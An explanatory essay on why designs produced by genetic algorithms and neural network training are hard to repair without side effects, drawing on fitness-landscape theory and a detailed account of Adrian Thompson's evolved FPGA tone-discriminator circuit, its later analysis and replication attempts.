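# Why designs found by search resist targeted repair: from evolved circuits to large trained models

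## Search, interacting parts and repair: the ideas needed

Design by search means repeatedly changing candidate designs and keeping those that score better. Genetic algorithms and the training of neural networks, including every large language model, both work this way. Engineers have used genetic algorithms to find circuits, antenna shapes and timetables. In both methods, people choose the score and the kinds of change the search may try, but nobody decides how the parts of the finished design divide the work.

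That becomes a practical problem when the design has a fault. Its owner usually wants a targeted repair, which removes the fault and leaves all other behaviour as it was. Any other change the repair causes is a side effect. Someone repairing a bridge or a payroll program can consult a plan that gives the purpose of each part. A design found by search comes without a plan, and its parts may depend on one another in ways nobody has noticed, as happened in a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s to tell two tones apart. Much of the theory of why such dependence makes repair hard comes from biology.

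### One generation and one step

A genetic algorithm works on a population of candidate designs, each written as a string of symbols. In each generation, the program scores every candidate with a fitness function, discards the weaker ones, copies the stronger ones and makes random changes, called mutations, in the copies. Many versions also cross two survivors by joining a piece of one string to the rest of the other.

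*The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, by the theoretical biologists Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), includes a fitness function small enough to work through by hand. A design has three parts, each in state 0 or 1. Each part contributes a value between 0 and 1, and the design's fitness is the average of the three values.

| Design (parts 1, 2, 3) | Part 1 contributes | Part 2 contributes | Part 3 contributes | Fitness |
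|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Suppose the population is 000, 001, 010 and 011. The program keeps the best two, 011 and 001, and makes one mutated copy of each. Both mutations happen to change part 1. The copy of 011 becomes 111, and its score rises from 0.53 to 0.70. The copy of 001 becomes 101, and its score drops from 0.50 to 0.40. The next round of selection will keep 111 and discard 101, but the program never determines why the same change helped one design and harmed the other.

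Neural network training changes numbers instead of symbols. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations, and its weights are the numbers inside it that training sets. The counterpart of fitness is a loss, which training lowers, or a reward, which it raises. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight w it calculates ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L would change if that weight alone moved a little, and then it moves every weight a short way downhill:

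new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the length of the step. For example, a network with only two weights might multiply its input first by w₁ and then by w₂. If the input is 1 and the weights are 1 and 2, the output is 2. The right answer is 3, so the squared error, used here as the loss, is 1. The derivatives of the loss with respect to w₁ and w₂ are −4 and −2. With η at 0.1, the weights become 1.4 and 2.2, the output rises to 3.08 and the loss falls to 0.0064.

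The genetic algorithm had to build and score each mutant to find out whether its change helped. Gradient descent computes a useful direction of change for every weight at once. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing the derivatives, takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, and that ratio stays about the same however many weights the network has. This is why people train large models by gradient descent and keep genetic algorithms mostly for problems where they can't compute a derivative.

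The two methods create much the same problem for repair, though. Both use a score for what the whole design does, and both adjust each part to suit the current state of the others. In the two-weight network, the derivative for w₁ is 2(w₁w₂ − 3)·w₂, so the right change to w₁ depends on the current value of w₂.

### Engineering by decomposition

An engineer designing something with a thousand parts normally splits the job into subsystems, decides what each must deliver to the others, and then works on each more or less alone, rather than searching the space of thousand-part objects. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a theory of when this is possible.

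Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Inside, well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, temperatures vary little within any room, but the rooms may still differ a good deal from one another, and those differences take days to disappear. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it responds only to the other rooms' overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Simon called a system with these two properties nearly decomposable. In a table of how strongly each cubicle affects every other, with each room's cubicles listed together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small quantity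 ε.

Each block is a module, a group of parts that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. Ordinary repair relies on modules. A mechanic can replace a fuel pump without adjusting the brakes, because the pump strongly affects only the fuel system.

Simon expected evolution to produce systems like this, and argued for this with a parable about two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only a little work at each call. The other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch.

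This is a good argument about things that assemble from pieces and can fall apart halfway. It applies poorly to a genetic algorithm or a training run, where every candidate is complete from the start and the score measures only the performance of the whole. A tangled design that scores 0.70 will beat a tidy one that scores 0.69. Experiments since 2005 have shown that search can produce modules, but something in the set-up has to favour them.

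Simon also illustrates the search itself, using a safe with ten dials that each have a hundred settings. Opening it by blind trial and error takes, on average, fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred. Gradient descent gets something like a click from every weight, which accounts for a good part of its speed. But the right value of a weight can depend on the other weights, while a dial's correct setting is fixed, and this difference matters for repair. In the two-weight network, the right value of w₁ is 1.5 when w₂ is 2, and 3 when w₂ is 1.

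### What an interaction does to a repair

Two parts interact when the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other. Biologists call this epistasis when the parts are genes. In the table of three-part designs, parts 1 and 3 clearly interact with part 2 held at 0.

The design 000 scores 0.47. Changing part 1 alone raises the score to 0.83, a gain of 0.36, and changing part 3 alone raises it to 0.50, a gain of 0.03. Making both changes lowers it to 0.40, whereas it would rise to 0.86 if the two parts did not interact. The change to part 1 helps only if part 3 stays as it was. Two engineers who each tested one change on the original design would both see an improvement and miss the interaction.

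The loss comes from parts 2 and 3. Changing part 1 in design 001 raises its own contribution from 0.1 to 0.7, but lowers part 2's from 0.5 to 0.2 and part 3's from 0.9 to 0.3. Someone who inspected only part 1 would conclude that the repair had worked.

Sign epistasis is an interaction that turns a helpful change into a harmful one. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026) single it out in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* because it limits the order in which changes can accumulate. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) describe a measured example from the bacterium *E. coli* in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*. Five mutations in one gene affect resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. A bacterium could acquire them in 120 different orders, but natural selection could follow only 18.

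Sometimes no order of changes works. The design 111, which the genetic algorithm found above, scores 0.70. Changing part 1 lowers the score to 0.53, part 2 to 0.40 and part 3 to 0.63. The design 100 scores 0.83, but reaching it requires changing both parts 2 and 3, and either change alone lowers the score. A design that no single change can improve is called a local optimum. A search that tries one change at a time stops there, and so does a repairer who works the same way.

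### The NK model: how far one change spreads

Kauffman's NK model extends this picture to designs of any size. There are N parts, and the contribution of each depends on its own state and the states of K others. Each combination of those K + 1 states is assigned a random contribution between 0 and 1. (The three-part table is the case N = 3, K = 2.) Changing a part therefore replaces its contribution, and that of every part that depends on it, with fresh random numbers. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, compares this to pulling a card out of a house of cards, which must then be rebuilt from scratch.

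It is easy to count how many contributions go. Each of the N contributions depends on K + 1 parts, which makes N(K + 1) dependences, spread over N parts. One change thus redraws K + 1 contributions on average. For a design of 20 parts:

| K | Contributions redrawn by one change | Share left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 5 | 75% |
| 19 | 20 | 0% |

The last column also equals the correlation between the fitness values of two designs one change apart, according to a formula that Altenberg gives. At K = 0 targeted repair is trivial, because changing one part changes one contribution and leaves the other nineteen as they were. At K = 4 changing one part has four side effects on average. At K = 19 the altered design's score is unrelated to the old one's.

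After a search, fresh random numbers do damage because they are, on average, worse than the ones they replace. Kauffman and Weinberger simulated uphill walks from random starting designs, accepting only single changes that raised fitness. With 24 parts and K = 4, the walks ended at an average fitness of about 0.70, while a fresh draw averages 0.5. The search has already found unusually good combinations, and a blind change replaces several of them with ordinary ones. The model's most useful point for repair is that the better the search has done, the more there is to lose from disturbing its result.

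Interactions also increase the number of local optima, where a search can stop. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, the possible designs with 16 parts included about 26 local optima at K = 2, 184 at K = 4 and 1,109 at K = 8. When every part interacts with every other, the expected number for N parts is 2ᴺ/(N + 1), or roughly 50,000 for 20 parts.

K is harder to estimate in real systems. Kauffman and Weinberger fitted the model to antibodies, which improve through about six to eight mutations during an immune response, and got a K of about 40. They found this value by matching the length of the model's walks, not by counting which amino acids affect which. Parks and colleagues warn against reading K as the literal number of a gene's partners. Tenaillon (2014) raises a more general doubt in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*. In its most interesting range,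 the NK model has many peaks of different heights, whereas in most evolution experiments separate populations converge on similar fitness. The model is best used to show what dense interaction would do.

### Fisher's model: why a blind change usually harms

The second model has only one peak, and blind changes still fare badly. In *Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, a chapter of his 1930 book, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each independent respect in which the organism has to suit its surroundings. The perfect organism is another point, a distance z away. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and helps if it brings the organism closer to the perfect point.

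Let θ be the angle between the move and the straight line to the perfect point. The squared distance after the move is z² − 2zr cos θ + r², which is smaller than z² only if cos θ is greater than r/2z. In three dimensions that happens quite often. A move of one fifth of the distance (r/z = 0.2) helps with a chance of 0.45. In a space of many dimensions, nearly all directions lie almost at right angles to any given line, and cos θ scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that a random change helps is therefore about

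1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. Tenaillon gives the approximation as good for n above 10. With r/z at 0.2 throughout:

| n | r√n / 2z | Chance that the change helps | Total harm for each unit of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.16 | 13 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.023 | 236 |

The last column is based on Fisher's own comparison of how fast an organism would improve if selection kept every helpful change of a given size with how fast it would decline if selection kept every harmful one. The ratio of decline to improvement grows far faster than the chance of success shrinks, because a helpful change in many dimensions usually helps only slightly.

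The formula implies that a change of a given size is less likely to help a design that is already good. With n at 100, halving the design's distance from perfection lowers the chance that the change helps from 0.16 to 0.023. Experiments on viruses that infect bacteria support this. Tenaillon cites work in which up to 20% of mutations were beneficial in very unfit strains, while the experimenters detected no beneficial mutations in highly fit strains.

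Very small changes are the exception. As r shrinks towards zero, the chance of improvement rises towards one half, whatever n is. Fisher compared this to adjusting a microscope that is already in focus. A large random movement of the lenses will almost certainly spoil the image, but a movement much smaller than the finest adjustment the maker intended is as likely to sharpen it as to blur it. He concluded that evolution works by tiny steps. Half a century later, as Orr (1999) recounts in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, Motoo Kimura corrected this by pointing out that tiny improvements often die out by chance before they can spread, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. Repairers face a related trade-off, because a change small enough to be fairly safe may be too small to remove the fault.

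### What a repairer can know

Both models give the odds for a repairer who makes changes blindly. Any knowledge of the interactions improves those odds. In Fisher's model, a move straight towards the perfect point always helps if it is shorter than 2z. A move of 0.2z in that direction cuts the remaining distance by a fifth, whether there are 25 dimensions or 400. In the three-part example, someone who has the whole table can go from 111 to 100 in one operation.

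Learning fully how a design's parts interact can take a very large number of tests. Twenty parts with two states each make 190 pairs and 1,048,576 complete designs. Biologists who map a set of mutations exhaustively have to engineer and test every combination, and Nichol and colleagues report that by 2014 there were fewer than twenty such maps, none covering more than eight mutations. A network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of weights. Ablation, which means switching off or fixing one part to see what depends on it, takes fewer tests. But one-at-a-time ablation only shows what a part does while all the others stay as they are, and a second repair may change one of the others.

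Gradients offer another kind of partial knowledge. A repairer can compute the direction in weight space that most quickly reduces a fault on a set of examples. For a small step, the effect on another behaviour depends on the angle between that direction and the one that would improve the other behaviour. If the two directions are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the other behaviour, and if they point opposite ways, it makes that behaviour worse. The repairer can check this only for behaviours that have test examples, so the method cannot predict damage to a behaviour that nobody thought to test.

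Modules also change the odds of improvement. In the standard form of Fisher's model, every mutation affects every trait, but *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* (2026) uses a version in which a mutation affects only some of them. Nichol and colleagues report that adaptation slows at least in proportion to the number of traits, and that the slowdown is smaller when traits are grouped into modules. A modular design is easy to repair when its faults are local. Suppose 400 requirements fall into sixteen modules of 25, and a random change stays inside one module. If all the design's faults lie in that module, the chance of improvement is 0.31, the same as for 25 dimensions. If the faults are spread evenly over all 400 requirements, the same formula gives 0.023 again, because the module contains only a small part of the distance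 still to cover.

### Kinds of repair

Repairs to trained models differ in what they alter and in who or what chooses the alteration. An instruction patch is text that the developer adds to the model's standing instructions to suppress a fault. The weights stay the same, so whatever produced the fault is still there, and the developer can withdraw the patch quickly. In weight editing, the repairer computes a direct change to chosen weights to alter one behaviour or one fact without general retraining. This is the closest equivalent to replacing a component, and it depends on having found the right one.

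Corrective training lets gradient descent choose which weights to change. The developer assembles examples or rewards that penalise the fault and trains the existing model further on them. The developer does not need to know where the fault is, but training can change any weight if doing so lowers the new loss, including weights that other behaviours need. Engineers have similar options for a circuit designed by a genetic algorithm. They can alter a component by hand or run the algorithm again, starting from the faulty circuit.

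Retraining means training the model again, from an earlier point or from the beginning, with changed data, rewards or structure. It is the most expensive option for a large model, and because it is a new search, it may not produce the old design with the fault removed. The three-part table shows that the final design can depend on the route the search takes. From 000, two single changes raise the score. Changing part 1 leads directly to 100, which scores 0.83. Changing part 3 leads through 001 and 011 to 111, which scores 0.70, and every further single change from there lowers the score.

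## The evolved tone circuit, 1996 to 1999

Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, evolved his tone circuit with a genetic algorithm that built and tested every candidate on a real chip instead of simulating it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the experiment in full. The design occupies a hundred cells of the chip, so one person can test every part of it. By 1999 Thompson and a colleague could explain most of the circuit, but not how it measures time.

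### The chip, the task and the search

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). It is a grid of 64 by 64 logic cells, and a computer can change what each cell does and how it connects to its four neighbours by loading new bits into the chip's memory. Each cell has a function unit that combines up to three incoming signals using a logical rule such as AND or OR. Each of the cell's four outputs carries either the function unit's result or a signal passing straight through from another side, so a cell can act as a logic gate and a wire at the same time.

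Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Each cell takes 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits describes a whole circuit. The algorithm could try any string because no setting can damage the chip.

The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock could do this easily by counting ticks between one rise of the wave and the next, but Thompson supplied no clock and no timing components outside the chip. He recalled that many people thought the task impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 10 kHz tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long and one cycle of the 1 kHz tone at least 200,000 times as long.

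The search began with 50 random strings of bits. For each string, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded the bits and fed the circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order. An integrator added up the circuit's output voltage over each burst. The computer totalled these readings for each tone, scaled each total by a constant and based the score on the difference between them. A circuit scored well if its average output voltage differed greatly between the tones, whichever tone gave the higher voltage.

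The two constants in this score differ by less than 1%, and Thompson chose them so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. With equal constants, slight differences in how the integrator handled the two tones gave copying circuits a small positive score, and they became a local optimum that the search could not escape. An earlier version of the score registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. That version failed, and Thompson stressed that a useful score has to reward very small improvements.

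The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program bred the other 49 from randomly chosen parents, favouring those with high scores. It crossed the parents with a probability of 0.7 and made an average of 2.7 mutations per string. Each test took about five seconds, so the run of 5,000 generations lasted two to three weeks.

An oscilloscope showed how the best circuit of the day behaved:

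| Generation | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steadily high | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, irregular | Mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
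| 3,500 | Steadily low | Steadily high |

The search reached the final circuit indirectly. By generation 1,400 it had replaced a nearly perfect response to one tone with a rough response to both. By generation 2,800 the high and low outputs had swapped, which did not affect the score because it ignores the sign. Rare spikes remained at generation 3,500 and disappeared at around generation 4,100. The next thousand generations brought no visible change, and Thompson took the best individual of generation 5,000 as the final circuit.

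Thompson said that some of the intermediate waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors with high amplification. Designers follow rules that keep those transistors almost always fully on or fully off, so that they can treat the gate as a switch. They also divide the circuit into modules. Thompson imposed neither constraint. The final circuit is full of feedback loops, and he was not surprised that it lacked modularity, because nothing in the encoding favoured modules.

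In return, Thompson got a very small circuit. Taubes (1998) reports in the *Discover* article *Evolving A Conscious Machine* that Thompson estimated a human designer without a clock would have needed ten to a hundred times as many logic elements. Thompson was more guarded in his own paper, where he conceded that an exceptionally gifted designer might prove such a claim wrong.

### Finding the working parts by clamping

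To find which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path of wires and function units that could reach the output. He assumed that any input to a function unit might affect its result, even where the unit's logical rule ignored that input, because nobody knew how these gates behaved inside feedback loops. Only about half of the cells and wires had a path to the output.

He then looked for the largest set of cells whose function outputs he could fix, all at once, without changing the circuit's behaviour. He called this fixing "clamping". A program repeated four steps:

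1. Pick a cell at random and clamp its function output to a constant 0 or 1, also picked at random.
2. Measure the circuit's fitness, using a longer test than the search had used.
3. If the fitness has fallen, release the clamp. Otherwise leave it in place.
4. Pick another cell, keeping all the successful clamps on.

Clamping is a form of ablation, and researchers now do much the same to parts of trained neural networks. Keeping the earlier clamps on reveals dependencies that testing each cell alone would miss. If the circuit works without either of two cells but fails without both, each cell will look unnecessary when tested alone. When the first cell stays clamped, clamping the second makes the circuit fail, which shows that the circuit needs one of them.

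The procedure still went wrong for certain cells in the top left corner of the grid. Clamping any one of them lowered the fitness too little for the test to detect, so the program left each clamp in place, and once it had clamped them all, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson had to step in, comparing several runs of the program and watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch rare spikes after a new clamp.

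People who test repairs one at a time can have the same problem. Suppose a test detects only losses of 1% or more, and each of twenty repairs causes a loss of 0.4%. Every repair passes, but the total loss is about 8%. Comparing each version only with the one before it will never reveal this loss, so the tester also has to compare the latest version with the original.

Thompson was left with 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some had no connected path to the output, and he shaded these grey in his diagram. Clamping a grey cell in the top left corner caused only slight damage, either stray pulses or a small delay before the output changed with the tone. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right damaged performance severely. Two active connections pass through that cell, but the clamp did not affect them. It held constant only the cell's function unit, whose output connects to nothing.

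In 1996 Adrian Thompson could only suggest how an unconnected cell might affect the others, perhaps through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbours. Either way, the wiring diagram did not show every interaction between cells. In an ordinary design, an engineer could safely reuse unconnected cells for another job, but doing so here could have broken the tone circuit.

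He could clamp the function outputs of the other 68 cells all at once without affecting the circuit's behaviour, though some of these cells still carried signals between other cells. He suspected that the search had favoured circuits with few working cells. In earlier work he had shown that genetic algorithms like this one can favour circuits that mutations tend not to disturb, and a circuit that depends on fewer cells has fewer places where a mutation can do harm.

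### Heat, cold and a different part of the chip

The search tested only two frequencies, but the final circuit also responded sensibly to others. At a chip temperature of about 31°C, Thompson measured a steady 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz and a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz. In between, the output flickered, spending more time at 5 volts as the frequency rose.

Temperature moves this boundary. The chip had stayed within about 5°C of its usual temperature during the search, and the circuit works perfectly over that 10°C range. Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In the heat the boundary moved up, and the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. In the cold it moved down, and the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for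 a small fraction of the time. Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more of the circuit, because its only reference for time is the physical behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

Components also vary slightly from one part of a chip to another. To see how much this mattered, he loaded the whole final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The individual that had been best in the original region lost about 7% of its fitness, but another came within 0.1% of perfect fitness. The search recovered perfect performance in the new region after only 100 more generations. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best individual deteriorated, but another worked perfectly.

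At five seconds a test, 100 generations take about seven hours, compared with roughly twelve days for the 4,100 generations that produced the first flawless circuit. The repair required no diagnosis. It was helped by the many slight variants of one design in the population, including one that already suited the new region almost perfectly. Saving only the best circuit would have lost that head start. After the repair, the circuit that was now best in the new region did worse in the old one. Thompson planned to avoid this by scoring each circuit on several chips and at several temperatures at once.

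Continued search could also give the circuit a new task. Davidson (1997), in the *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, reports that it was fairly easy to continue the search until the circuit could tell the spoken words "go" and "stop" apart. Davidson does not say whether the adapted circuit could still distinguish the original tones.

### Whether anyone needs to understand the circuit

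Davidson quotes Pierre Marchal, of the Swiss Centre for Electronics and Microtechnology, arguing roughly that understanding a circuit may be unnecessary if more search can mend it in a day. Marchal pointed out that engineers never test every possibility inside a conventional microprocessor either, and that it took a year for anyone to find the bug in Intel's Pentium chip. When a problem turns up in an evolved circuit, the engineer can add another requirement to the fitness test and evolve a better circuit. Inman Harvey, who led the Sussex research centre, was less comfortable with evolved parts in safety-critical equipment. He asked who would guarantee such a part and whom people could sue if it failed. Both agreed that safety would have to come from exhaustive testing.

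In 1999, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell discussed a weakness in this approach. A search runs so many tests that each one has to be short. But even a simple electronic system can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour because of its own dynamics, without any outside disturbance. A five-second test will almost never catch this. Adding a requirement to the fitness test therefore works only for problems that are already known and appear quickly. For slower ones, the engineer needs some knowledge of what happens inside the circuit.

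Thompson and Layzell also questioned what such knowledge could look like. Engineers usually explain a system by functional decomposition, dividing it into subsystems with separate roles. Each subsystem depends mainly on what the others do and hardly at all on how they do it. Thompson and Layzell argued that an evolved system may have no such decomposition, in which case the question of what a given part is for may have no answer. An analyst can still ask narrower questions, such as whether the circuit will keep working for years.

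Their methods owed as much to neuroscience as to electronics. An analyst can expose the circuit to abnormal conditions, probe its internal signals, apply standard electronics theory where it fits, simulate the circuit, or rebuild it from different components. Activity inside the chip can be detected from its power consumption and sometimes with a tuned radio receiver. An analyst may also learn from the circuit's ancestors, where a mechanism can be easier to see before further search refines it, or from comparing the circuit with other good ones in the same population. These last two methods require saved intermediate results from the search.

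### What the 1999 analysis found

Thompson and Layzell began by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate and drawing the circuit as a logic diagram, which they divided into three parts, A, B and C. Many of the gates compute functions such as AND and OR, in which one input can determine the output regardless of the others. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input always outputs 0. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every feedback loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, every gate in these two parts settles at a fixed value, which it keeps until the input goes low again. The circuit's output comes from a loop in part C that holds its own value.

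They then observed that the output changes only right after the input falls from high to low. A single pulse is enough to determine the output, which goes high after a pulse of 50 microseconds (half a cycle at 10 kHz) and low after a pulse of 500 microseconds (half a cycle at 1 kHz). The correct output appears within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

This was very strange, because the circuit seemed to do nothing during the pulse that could have measured its length. Thompson and Layzell searched hard for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time, which sometimes changed or destroyed the circuit's behaviour. The cases where the circuit kept working included at least one signal from every feedback loop, and none showed any activity. They also built a detector from two of the chip's cells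 to catch pulses too brief to see from outside, and it caught none.

Attempts to copy the circuit also failed. The researchers tried many combinations of signal delays and stray capacitances (small amounts of unintended charge storage) in a standard circuit simulator, but the simulated version never reproduced the circuit's successful behaviour. They also built a version from separate chips, imitating how the FPGA makes its gates and modelling the relative delays, but it didn't work either. Both copies followed the same logic diagram as the original, so the original must rely on something the diagram leaves out.

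Thompson and Layzell found a better clue in an ancestor, the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. The output of its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. Yet the two circuits have identical logic diagrams. The mutations that separate them made changes such as switching the source of an input that a cell's function ignored. The ability to distinguish the tones thus began with a change that did not affect the logic diagram, and an engineer tidying up unused settings could have removed that change.

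The final circuit uses a similar oscillation. When the input falls, part A starts to oscillate, and for about the first 100 nanoseconds the pattern depends on the length of the pulse that just ended. Parts B and C turn this brief difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood B and C well enough to simulate them successfully, and found that the delays on the connections from A to B and C are crucial.

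This explained the role of the grey cells, which all lie beside the path of these signals or form part of it. Varying the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip, so Thompson and Layzell concluded that these cells fine-tune the delays.

The researchers never found out why part A starts in a different state after a longer pulse. They ruled out most candidate explanations, including continuing activity in the circuit, slow changes caused by its own heat, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between its two states. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but could not be sure.

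They could still answer their question about reliability without knowing how the timing works. Every high half-cycle of the input resets the whole circuit to the same stable logical state, which makes a slow build-up towards failure very unlikely.

The circuit can be only partly decomposed. Part A carries a trace of the pulse's length, and B and C convert it into an output, so the parts have roughly separate roles. But the circuit also depends on the exact delay between A and the others, and on some physical property of A that a logically identical copy lacks. An engineer who moved A, or replaced it with another part that had the same logic, could easily break the circuit. Correcting the circuit's temperature drift by hand would be even harder, since the drift may well come from the timing effect that nobody could explain.

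### Corrections to popular accounts

Popular accounts made the circuit seem stranger and more fragile than it was. Davidson counts 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no connection to the output, but the 32 already include the unconnected cells, as Taubes reports. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives the total as 37, probably by adding Davidson's two numbers.

Davidson also writes that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected the five cells. According to Damn Interesting, disabling any one of them was enough to stop it. Thompson reported that disabling one grey cell severely impaired the circuit, while disabling those in the top left corner had slight effects. Damn Interesting suggests that the cells act through "magnetic flux". Thompson listed electromagnetic coupling in 1996 as one of several possibilities, but the later analysis traced the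 cells' influence to signal delays and did not establish any magnetic effect.

The tone circuit's performance declined gradually outside the temperature range it had met in the search, with small errors about three degrees below that range and about seven degrees above it. Thompson and Layzell found that it performed worse on another chip, but they did not describe it as dead. The most persistent exaggerations about the circuit concern temperature and other chips. According to Taubes, Thompson's evolved circuits would not work after a change of a few degrees or a move to another chip of the same type. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes the tone circuit as working only at the temperature of the laboratory. Partial failure is much easier to repair by further search than total failure. Variants of a circuit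 that has lost 7% of its fitness still differ enough in score for the algorithm to select among them, whereas circuits with no output all score the same.

### Later attempts to repeat the experiment

The experiment soon became difficult to repeat because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series of chips and manufacturers stopped publishing what the configuration bits in their later chips meant. Work on other materials continued. In *Evolution in materio*, Harding and Miller (2004) described a tone discriminator they had evolved in liquid crystal.

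Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) returned to the original method in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, after other engineers had worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. They evolved an oscillator on 96 of its logic blocks and then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. On two of them it gave no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. An evolved circuit can therefore fail completely on another chip, though Thompson's circuit is a poor example of this. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the oscillator's frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. The oscillator recovered once the chip cooled.

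Whitley and colleagues also designed a simple unclocked oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips, a comparison that helps to separate the effects of search from those of working without a clock. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%, so unclocked circuits vary from chip to chip even when a person designs them. But the hand-made oscillator ran on all four chips, whereas the evolved one did not work at all on two of the three chips it was moved to. With one circuit of each kind, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the search had produced a circuit that depended on peculiarities of a single chip.

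In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still trying to recreate the tone circuit. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports success on an iCE40, using a set-up that could load configurations more than 130 times as fast as earlier attempts. The method evidently still works, but it produced a new circuit on a different chip, which does not explain how part A of Thompson's original circuit registers the length of a pulse.

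## Circuits that used their surroundings, and repair by repeating the search, 1998 to 2006

Thompson's tone circuit depended on some physical property of its own chip. His colleague Paul Layzell ran a separate series of searches that produced circuits that depended on things outside the circuit, such as nearby computers and his measuring instrument. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes these experiments.

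A circuit like this can stop working when its surroundings change, even if the circuit itself has not. Its owner can look for the condition that changed or run the search again under the new conditions. When a satellite mission's orbit changed, NASA engineers repeated the search for its antennas and had new ones within a month.

### Ten transistors and a 25 kHz target

An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a regular rate without an input signal. Designers normally set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains. Slow oscillations need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell wanted a search to find an oscillator with a precise frequency and no capacitors.

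He built a board covered in electronic switches and plugged ten transistors into it. Each setting of the switches wired the transistors together differently, and a desktop computer could load a new circuit in less than a thousandth of a second. The switches were also semiconductor devices, with a little resistance, capacitance and inductance, so they could affect a circuit's behaviour as well as connect its parts.

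The search was hard to start. Logic gates joined in a loop are likely to oscillate, but transistors do so only at precise operating voltages and currents, which almost never arise by chance. Preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this. Layzell therefore rewarded the strength of the output as well, even if the output was just noise:

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

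Here a is the average amplitude and f the average frequency over 20 samples, which together took 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest sampled frequencies are f_min and f_max, so their ratio rewards a steady output, and k is a constant. The target was 25 kHz. The second term is 25,000k for a perfectly steady signal at 25 kHz, and 18,000k for a signal that averages 20 kHz and whose lowest frequency is 90% of its highest. Signals at or below 60 Hz scored only a, because Layzell did not want to reward circuits for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

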